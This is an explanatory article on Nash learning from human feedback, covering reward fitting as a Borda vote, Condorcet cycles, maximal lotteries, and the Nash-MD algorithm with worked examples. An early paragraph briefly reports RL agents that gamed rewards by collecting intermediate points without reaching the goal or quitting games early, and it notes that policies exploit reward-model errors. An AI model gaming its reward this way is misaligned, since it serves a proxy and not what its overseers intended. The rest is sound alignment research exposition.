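# Nash Learning from Human Feedback and the von Neumann Winner as an Alignment Target

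## Training language models on human comparisons

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgments to give each response a score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Instead of scoring responses, NLHF sets up a game in which two models answer the same question and the model whose answer people prefer wins the point. It then trains towards the equilibrium of that game. Researchers call the equilibrium strategy a von Neumann winner, meaning a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. This approach matters because most people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

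### Policies, rewards and the RLHF pipeline

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. It draws each successive fragment of the response at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different responses. The model therefore gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y | x). Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more frequent.

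Reinforcement learning requires someone to specify a reward. In chess the reward can be based on wins, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a worried student, and a poor formula can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which agents collected intermediate rewards without achieving the actual goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons of behaviour. People can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to say why.

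OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), set the pattern for training language models on human comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a single response y and returns one number. The language model then answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more probable. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

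RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining on web text into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF belongs to preference training, which largely targets style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

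To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Write P(A ≻ B) for the probability that a judge picked at random prefers A to B. The model assumes that

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the data.

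The reinforcement learning step has a brake on it. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will exploit its errors. Training therefore charges the policy for straying from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price. If one could choose the probabilities freely, the best policy would be

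π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 148. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that small mistakes in the scores can thus cause large shifts in behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut from 2023, trains the policy on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model, but it solves the same problem and its loss makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

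### Why scores cannot hold a cycle

InstructGPT's judges agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. The Bradley-Terry model treats the remaining disagreement as noise around scores that everyone shares. But people may also disagree because they want different things, and then the scores can fail in a way that more data won't fix.

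Scores put responses in a single order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The Bradley-Terry model also determines how strongly judges should prefer A to C, because it equates score differences with log-odds, which therefore add. If judges prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C by four to one, or 80% of the time.

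Real groups need not oblige. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that gave NLHF its name, construct a case with three people and three responses. Their rankings, with the responses relabelled A, B and C, are these:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C. If scores could represent the group's preferences, the group would also prefer A to C, but persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, even though every person in the table has a consistent ranking. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

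A single person's choices can also go round in a circle, but that is a different phenomenon. Imagine a judge who picks the more accurate of two responses unless they are close in accuracy, in which case the shorter one wins. Take a long and very accurate response, a medium one, and a short and rather inaccurate one. This judge prefers the medium to the long, the short to the medium, and then, because the gap in accuracy is now too wide to ignore, the long to the short. Whether people really behave like this is an old question in psychology; Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* dates from 1969. One might put a personal cycle down to error or to a crude rule of thumb, and hope to train it away with better instructions. A majority cycle offers nothing to correct, since every judge involved already has a consistent ranking. (How often either kind turns up in real preference data is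 an empirical matter, and a contested one.)

Policies can form cycles even when one consistent judge does all the comparing. In another example from Munos and colleagues, responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the larger. One policy picks at random, with equal odds, from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. A policy that always answers 9 would still never lose to any of them, whereas the three-person case has no unbeatable response.

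### Reward fitting as a voting rule

When no score fits, reward fitting still returns scores, and a theorem says which. Fix a prompt, and let D be the pool from which developers draw the responses that judges compare. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against that pool:

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Suppose the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. If the fitting loss has a minimum, the scores at that minimum rank the responses exactly by Borda score.

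The proof is short. A small change in r(y) changes the loss in proportion to

E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

At the minimum, this must be zero for every y in the pool, so the average win rate that the scores predict for y equals its actual average win rate, Borda(y). The predicted average, E[σ(t − r(z))] with t = r(y), strictly increases with t. One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

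The fitted scores match each response's average win rate but can still mispredict every pair. In the three-person cycle, each response beats one rival two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three average one half. Their fitted scores are therefore equal, and the reward model predicts even odds for every pair, although the three people split two to one on each.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for RLHF, adding a small penalty on large scores because the score of a response that won every comparison would otherwise grow without bound. They also explain that the averaging matters because fitting pools judgments shaped by hidden context, their term for anything that sways a judge but never reaches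 the reward model. Hidden context may be the judge's identity, a passing lapse, or an instruction to judge harmlessness in one batch of data and helpfulness in another. In their hypothetical example, an assistant for college applicants learns from mostly well-off users to say less about a grant for low-income students, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the minority a great deal. Dropping the score would not by itself fix this, because a comparison alone does not record how much anyone cared.

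A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the pool, and so does the ranking that reward fitting produces. If the three-person example also includes a paraphrase of C that people regard as equal to C, B's average rises to 54% because it beats both versions, and A's drops to 46% because it loses to both. B now has the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed. Adding a paraphrase of A instead would put C on top, and adding a paraphrase of B would put A on top.

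This can happen even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A gets the higher score in a pool of A and B alone. When C is added, B overtakes A because all five people prefer B to C, while only three prefer A to C. B's average win rate is then 63% and A's is 57%, counting a response against itself as a half. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that unless Bradley-Terry describes the preferences exactly, some change in how often each response appears will change the fitted scores.

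Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, produced the effect in an experiment. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When the researchers trained on a second dataset with near-copies added, descriptions about art scored highest. Because the judges were simulated and the copies were planted deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, and the researchers make no claim about that. Still, language models produce many paraphrases, so near-copies are common.

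Actual reward models do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. They are neural networks that use the same parameters to score every response to every prompt, so raising one score changes others. The resulting ranking can be worse than Borda's. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can give the lower score to a response that every judge prefers. They also note that many developers replace the judges' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting. In the idealised setting, this yields a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

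### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Game theory can handle circular preferences, as rock-paper-scissors illustrates. In this two-player zero-sum game, each player chooses a move without seeing the other's, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. No single move is safe, since each loses to another, but a player can randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move.

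Some mixtures are better than others. If someone plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. If someone plays each move a third of the time, every move against them wins, loses and draws equally often, so no strategy gains anything on average. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, as when both players use this even mixture. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a Nash equilibrium. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy also secures the best average result a player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the probabilities in advance.

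The three-person cycle has the same structure. Two players each put forward a response, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer theirs. The payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best move. A player who always answers A loses two to one to a player who answers C. A player who picks A, B or C with equal probability averages 1/2 against A, because the three responses score 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 against it. The average is also 1/2 against B and C.

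That makes the even mixture unbeatable, but not obviously good. It picks a response at random, so people who ask the same question get different answers, and some get the one they like least. A developer might prefer a compromise response, even one that loses a majority vote to another response, or a model that asks what the user wants. Reward fitting hardly settles the matter either, because one extra paraphrase can determine which response gets the highest reward. This leaves open what training should aim at when no score fits people's preferences.

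## 1785 to 2015: from voting cycles to the von Neumann winner

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, raised the question of what to choose when majority preferences form a cycle in a 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. He proposed comparing candidates two at a time and keeping the majority's preference for each pair, a method Ramon Llull had already suggested in the thirteenth century. Condorcet then found that three voters with consistent rankings can produce a cycle, as the three people in Munos and colleagues' example do.

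Monjardet (2005) recounts in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"* that Condorcet believed the candidates had a true order of merit, which each ballot reflects with errors. He therefore looked for the ranking that the ballots support best. When the majorities among three candidates form a cycle, this means reversing the one with the smallest margin. Bradley-Terry reward models similarly assume a true order observed with errors.

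Suppose that judges prefer response A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.8. Condorcet's remedy for this cycle reverses the closest contest, B against C, and gives the order C, A, B. The Borda score also favours C, which wins 60% of the time on average, while A and B each win 45%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. But a model that always answers C loses 60% of the time to one that always answers B.

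Condorcet's successors mostly ignored the problem. In 1865 the historian of probability Isaac Todhunter found this part of the essay "of too little value to detain us any longer". The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud revived the problem in 1952, a year after Kenneth Arrow's book on social choice had made the aggregation of preferences a subject for economists. Guilbaud also calculated how often three options form a cycle if every ranking is equally likely. This happens 5.6% of the time with three voters, rising to about 8.8% in very large electorates.

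### A lottery in place of a winner

Germain Kreweras, another French mathematician, gave up the demand for a single winner. In a paper printed in 1965, he proposed choosing a lottery that gives each option a probability, such that no rival beats it on average. His version counted only which option wins each pair, not by how much. Fishburn (1984) arrived at the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. He wanted a procedure that turns paired votes into a lottery "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and then draws the winner from it. Voting theorists still use his term for such a lottery, "maximal lottery".

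The margins hold all the information that the procedure needs. Write M(x, y) for the margin of x over y, which is the probability that a random judge prefers x minus the probability that the judge prefers y. The margin matrix lists these numbers for every pair:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the game on this matrix, one player chooses a row and the other a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where they meet. If the row player draws from a lottery p and the column player from a lottery q, the average payment is

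pᵀMq = the sum of p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) over all pairs x, y.

The lottery p is a von Neumann winner if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. A win rate equals (1 + margin)/2, so this condition means that p wins at least half the time against every rival. We only need to check the rivals that always give one fixed response, because p's win rate against any other rival is an average of its win rates against those.

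In the example the von Neumann winner uses all three responses. Its average margin against itself is zero, and none of its margins against A, B and C may fall below zero, so all three must equal zero exactly:

- against A: −0.4 p(B) + 0.6 p(C) = 0
- against B: 0.4 p(A) − 0.2 p(C) = 0
- against C: −0.6 p(A) + 0.2 p(B) = 0

Hence p(B) is three times p(A), and p(C) is twice p(A). The probabilities are 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. Every rival then wins exactly half the time:

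| Rival always answers | Share from drawing A | Share from drawing B | Share from drawing C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.083 | 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.150 | 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/6 × 0.7 = 0.117 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.250 | 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.133 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033 | 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 | 0.5 |

B's Borda score ties for last, but B gets the largest share because it is the only response that beats C, and C beats A by the widest margin in the cycle. Kreweras's version, which ignores the size of the margins, would give each response a third.

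In any cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here those margins are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, credit this rule to a 1945 paper by Irving Kaplansky.

Under this rule, an option can lose probability by gaining support. Suppose A improves, so that it now beats B with probability 0.9. The margin between A and B, which is C's weight, doubles to 0.8, and the new probabilities are 1/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 1/2 for C. B still gets three times as much probability as A, but both have lost probability to C because B, the only option that beats C, has become a worse choice. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, and Rivest and Shen count it among the method's potentially confusing properties.

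### Existence and uniqueness

The example had a solution, and von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that every margin matrix with finitely many options has one. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives a short proof. Beyond the theorem, it needs only the fact that the matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that the margin of x over y is the negative of the margin of y over x. Swapping the players therefore flips the sign of the payment: pᵀMq = −qᵀMp.

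Let v be the best average payment that the row player can guarantee, so that v is the maximum over p of the minimum over q of pᵀMq. The minimax theorem allows the order to change:

v = max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq.

Skew-symmetry turns the right-hand side into

min over q of max over p of (−qᵀMp) = −(max over q of min over p of qᵀMp).

The expression in the last bracket is the definition of v with p and q swapped, so v = −v, and v must be zero. A lottery p that attains the maximum therefore has an average margin of at least zero against every q, which makes it a von Neumann winner. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds one in time polynomial in the number of options.

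There can be more than one von Neumann winner. If judges split evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two qualifies. But Brandt points out that the matrices with several winners have measure zero, so a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a single winner with probability one. In 1997, the economists Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved that there is always exactly one winner if an odd number of people each submit a strict ranking.

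The odd number matters because it makes every margin between two different options odd, when margins are counted in people instead of percentages. Suppose that p and q were two different von Neumann winners, and let S contain every option that at least one of them uses. Neither can beat the other, and neither can have a negative margin against any option, so both must tie with every option in S. Those ties form a system of linear equations with p and q as two independent solutions, but the margin matrix on S has too high a rank to allow two. To show this, we remove one option if S has an odd number, so that the number left, k, is even. The determinant of the remaining matrix is a sum of odd terms, one for each rearrangement of the k options that leaves none in its place. For even k the number of these rearrangements is odd (1 for two options, 9 for four), so the determinant is odd and cannot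 be zero.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner gives it all the probability. Suppose x has a positive margin against every other option, and let p be any lottery that sometimes draws something else. Against a rival that always answers x, p ties when it draws x and has a negative margin otherwise. Its average margin is below zero, so p is not a von Neumann winner, and only the lottery that always draws x remains. In the earlier five-person example, where reward fitting prefers B, the von Neumann winner therefore answers A every time. The size of the majorities doesn't matter, so a response that beats every rival by 51% to 49% still gets probability one.

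### The case from consistency

One argument for the rule is that it is hard to beat. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig gave another in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015; published in *Econometrica* in 2016). They asked which rules behave consistently when the set of voters or options changes, and set out two requirements.

Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters each choose the same lottery, the two groups together also choose it. Without this requirement, an organiser could change the result by dividing voters into districts.

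Composition consistency applies to variants, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding variants of B must not change the probabilities of A and C, and the variants must split B's probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. In the example, B has probability 1/2. If a developer replaces B with two versions and most judges prefer the first, the first gets the full 1/2. If the developer uses three versions that form an even cycle, each gets 1/6. Borda scores fail this test, as the paraphrases in the three-person example showed.

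The two requirements reopen an eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Borda's rule satisfies population consistency, but its result can change when copies of an option are added. Several rules in Condorcet's tradition avoid this problem, but H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies population consistency. With three options, the conflict appears once electorates reach nine voters. Brandl and colleagues proved that, under a few background conditions, no deterministic rule meets both requirements. Among rules that may return lotteries, only the maximal lottery meets both.

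The maximal lottery satisfies population consistency because a lottery with no negative margin in either of two groups has none when the groups' margins are added together. Proving that no other rule meets both requirements is harder. Roughly, Brandl and colleagues suppose that a rule meets both but returns a lottery that some rival beats. They then construct a whole region of possible electorates in which this rule must return an even lottery over several options. Some electorates in that region have a Condorcet winner, and the two requirements force the rule to return that winner too. The rule would then return more than one lottery across an entire region, which violates a background condition that allows this only in exceptional cases.

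The original theorem described electorates by the fraction of voters holding each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended it to electorates with a finite number of voters and weakened the background conditions. They also showed that their version requires an unlimited supply of possible options. With a finite supply of five or more, other rules can meet both requirements, although the lotteries those rules return are still approximately maximal.

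A more basic limit is that the two requirements concern consistency and barely constrain whether the outcome is good. Brandl and Brandt mention a rule that reverses every voter's ranking and then computes the maximal lottery. It satisfies both requirements, and only a weak background condition excludes it, namely that with one voter and two options the rule must not always pick the option the voter likes less. So the theorem gives someone who accepts lotteries and cares about the two kinds of consistency a strong reason to prefer maximal lotteries to other ways of combining the same ballots, but it does not ensure that the options or the judgments are good.

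### Objections to deciding by lot

Many people dislike deciding public questions at random. The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson stated the objection precisely. If the outcome depends on a random draw, it depends on something unrelated to the voters' preferences, so it cannot be a pure expression of their will.

Rivest and Shen reply that Riker and Myerson "have it backwards". They compare two voting systems by having each pick a winner from the same ballots and counting how many voters prefer each outcome. By that standard no system beats the maximal lottery, while in a cycle every deterministic choice loses to some alternative. They add that officials already use chance to settle ties. Between June 2009 and February 2010, candidates in Cave Creek, Arizona drew cards for a council seat, a coin toss decided the mayor's office in Wendell, Idaho, and dice resolved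 a council election in Sealy, Texas. In *Rolling the Dice*, Brandt (2017) gives the general reason for using chance, which is that if one person prefers a and another prefers b, any fixed choice favours either a person or an option.

The argument from optimality is weaker than it sounds, because optimality here means a guarantee against the worst rival. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, whom they placed at random on a sphere. The lottery's outcome beat plurality voting's by an average of about three votes per election, and beat that of the Schulze method, a deterministic rule, by less than a hundredth of a vote. A deterministic variant that always elects the option with the highest probability in the lottery did slightly better against the other systems than the lottery itself, but it loses the guarantee. In the A, B, C example, this variant always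 answers B, so an opponent who knows that can answer A and win 70% of the time.

Another worry is that the public may not accept the method. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who rediscovered it in 1992 while asking whether to put Condorcet's ideas into practice, considered it entirely fair but doubted that every society would accept so much reliance on chance. They noted that ancient Athens filled public offices by lot. Brandl and colleagues agree that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but they answer in part that the rule seldom needs a lottery, because most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner. They cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters, using a common model of political opinion, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the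 time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty, a drop that matters for any setting with a great many options.

Lotteries also carry risk, and someone who faces a single important decision may prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with a better average. Brandl and colleagues therefore recommend lotteries for decisions that recur often and matter little each time, such as where coworkers eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also be used as shares of time or money, without a random draw.

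Regret after the draw is a harder objection to answer. In the example, the lottery picks A one time in six, and 80% of judges would then rather have had C. Every deterministic choice in a cycle has the same defect, so this does not count against lotteries in particular. But the economist Richard Zeckhauser found in 1969 that majority preferences can cycle over lotteries too. In the three-person cycle, where person 1 ranks the options C-A-B, person 2 B-C-A and person 3 A-B-C, the von Neumann winner picks each option with probability 1/3. Persons 1 and 2 would both vote to replace it with a lottery that gives A 1/6, B 1/3 and C 1/2. Person 1 would have a better chance of getting their favourite and the same chance of getting their worst option, while person 2 would have the same chance of their favourite and a smaller chance of their worst.

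Brandt notes that when there is no Condorcet winner, some majority can overturn any lottery in this way. The von Neumann winner is unbeaten when we compare one draw from each lottery and average over people and draws, because person 3's larger loss then exactly cancels the other two people's gains. This comparison fits a judge who sees two responses, each a draw from a lottery, but citizens voting on a constitution might reasonably compare the lotteries themselves.

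Random dictatorship is an alternative to maximal lotteries that also uses chance. It picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, so with two options each wins in proportion to its support. The minority's favourite therefore has a chance of winning, whereas the maximal lottery always picks the majority's. But random dictatorship satisfies fewer people on average. If two people prefer a and one prefers b, each person gets their preferred option with an average probability of 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 under random dictatorship. Fishburn and William Gehrlein (1977) found that each rule has attractive properties that the other lacks. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only efficient rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, so voters can sometimes manipulate maximal lotteries.

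Rivest and Shen argue that the lottery can pick an option even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it, whereas Fishburn had shown that this never happens when each voter has a consistent ranking. Their counterexample needs voters whose own preferences run in a circle. In it, everyone prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the voters had consistent rankings, everyone who prefers B to C would also prefer A to C, so a majority could not prefer C to A.

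### Dueling bandits

The name "von Neumann winner" comes from research on search engines. A company with several ways of ranking web pages can compare two of them by mixing their results in one list and recording which one's links a user clicks. Clicks are poor evidence of how good a single ranking is, but more reliable evidence of which of two rankings is better. In 2009 Yisong Yue and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into the dueling bandits problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks two actions, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best action.

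Most earlier work assumed that there is a Condorcet winner, an action that beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tested this assumption on 136 ranking methods from a standard dataset, with simulated users seeking general information on a broad topic. The chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell rapidly as they compared more methods. So they adopted a goal from game theory that always exists.

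They also had a practical reason to care about copies, because a learner often searches a huge class of policies, such as all decision trees of some kind, and many of them behave identically. Adding duplicates to the class can change the Borda and Copeland winners, but the von Neumann winner still does as well as before against every policy.

"Contextual" refers to information that arrives before each choice, such as the user's query. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as a single move in a very large game, whose payoffs are win rates averaged over contexts. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over policies that beats or ties every policy in the class. Because win rates are averaged, the winner can still do badly on particular queries if it does well enough on others. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, later proved that NLHF approximates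 the same rule for language models.

Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million margin matrices from the search data, and the von Neumann winner never randomized over more than five ranking methods. It used one or three in the vast majority of cases and five in fewer than 0.03%. This reflects the structure of that dataset and does not hold in general. Brandt reports that for random matrices, under fairly general symmetric distributions, maximal lotteries spread their probability over half the options on average.

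To find the winner from duels alone, Dudík and colleagues let two copies of a learning algorithm play each other. In each round, both copies receive the context and choose an action, a user's response decides the duel, and each copy adjusts towards policies that would have done well against its opponent. Nir Ailon and colleagues had suggested this method, called "sparring", in 2014. Sparring needs memory and computing time in proportion to the number of policies, which rules out large classes. Dudík and colleagues therefore added two algorithms whose memory and computing time grow only with the logarithm of that number, if a separate program can find the best policy for any given set of losses.

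## 2023: Nash learning from human feedback

The learner in Dudík and colleagues' work makes one choice per query. A robot makes a long series of choices, and a judge may only be able to compare finished attempts. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to look for a von Neumann winner in this setting. They set up a game in which two players each control their own copy of the environment and can't see the other's. Only the reward connects the copies, and it is the probability that a judge prefers the first player's attempt to the second's. At any equilibrium of this game, both players' policies are von Neumann winners for the original problem. If judges care only about how an attempt ends, each player can run an existing learning algorithm on its own copy, much as in sparring.

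Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues' paper with introducing the approach to reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues point to earlier work from 2022 that sought the same solution with an algorithm that was too slow in general. Both papers are theoretical. In December 2023 Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released the paper that brought the idea to language models. They treat a whole response as a single move, so the game has one round per prompt.

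### The preference game

NLHF starts by replacing the reward model with a preference model, P(y ≻ y′ | x), which takes a prompt x and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues gave a language model a text and two summaries, and instructed it to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2. They converted one of the model's output numbers into a probability, then trained the model on human comparisons by minimising −log P(chosen ≻ rejected). Reward fitting minimises the same quantity, but it must compute the probability from the difference between two scores, a constraint that a preference model doesn't have.

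The win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of these probabilities over prompts and over the responses that the two policies give. The aim is the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Each policy π has a lowest win rate, against the rival π′ that does best against it, and π* is the policy for which this lowest win rate is highest. By the minimax theorem, that value is one half, so π* is the von Neumann winner.

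In practice a developer has only an estimate of P, which is most reliable for responses like those in the training data. Munos and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to the game, as RLHF does to its reward:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and τ controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, as β did in RLHF. Each player's payoff is reduced by a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy and increased by its opponent's penalty. Adding the opponent's penalty keeps the payoffs summing to one, and it doesn't change either player's best response because neither controls the other's policy.

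Against a fixed opponent π′, the best policy has the same form as the solution to the RLHF problem, with a win rate in place of the score:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′) / τ).

At the equilibrium, π and π′ are the same policy, so each response's probability depends on how well it does against that policy. The equilibrium is unique because two equilibria of a zero-sum game would each be a best reply to the other as well as to itself, and the formula gives only one best reply to any opponent. The penalty therefore removes the ties that can leave the original game with several von Neumann winners, though the regularised equilibrium generally isn't a von Neumann winner itself.

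The size of τ matters greatly. Munos and colleagues set it to 0.008 in their experiment. At that value, a lead of one percentage point in win rate multiplies the odds of one response over another by 3.5, and a lead of ten points multiplies them by about 270,000.

### Nash-MD

The paper's main algorithm, Nash-MD, finds the regularised equilibrium by making repeated small updates to a policy. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods. The version used here multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. Below, π_t is the policy after t updates and η_t is the step size. For a single prompt, each update has three steps.

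1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is geometric, which means multiplying powers of the two probabilities and rescaling so that they sum to one: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_t τ) · π_ref(y)^(η_t τ). The exponent η_t τ lies between 0 and 1 and is the reference policy's share in the mixture.
2. Compute the win rate of every response y against this mixture, P(y ≻ m_t).
3. Reweight the mixture by those win rates: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η_t · P(y ≻ m_t)).

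Take the earlier cycle in which judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6, and C to A with 0.8. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third, the current policy favours A, τ is 0.1 and η_t is 5. The reference policy's share is then one half, and the update works out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mixture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
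| Win rate against the mixture | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| New policy | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

C gains because it beats A, which the mixture gives half the time. As C becomes common, B will start to gain in turn.

Munos and colleagues prove that the policies settle down anyway. With the step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T updates satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π*_τ is the regularised equilibrium. The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the equilibrium policy's responses. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound, while halving τ quadruples it.

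The proof follows this distance, D_t, through a single update and shows that

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t τ) · D_t + 2η_t².

Mixing in the reference policy shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by the factor 1 − η_t τ, but it also pulls the policy towards the reference and away from the equilibrium. The reweighting step makes up for this. The equilibrium policy never loses to the mixture in the regularised game, so the win rates against the mixture favour the equilibrium's responses by at least enough to cancel the pull. The remaining term, 2η_t², allows for overshooting. The step size falls over time so that the overshooting dies away.

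This guarantee applies to the last iterate, the policy that training ends with. Older methods for solving games often guarantee only that the average of all the policies during training approaches equilibrium, while the current policy may keep circling it. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player repeatedly takes the best reply to the average of its opponent's past strategies. With language models, this would require storing many models and generating text from each, which takes a lot of memory and compute. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference model. Its bound also doesn't contain the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model, or the probability of the rarest response, which is close to zero.

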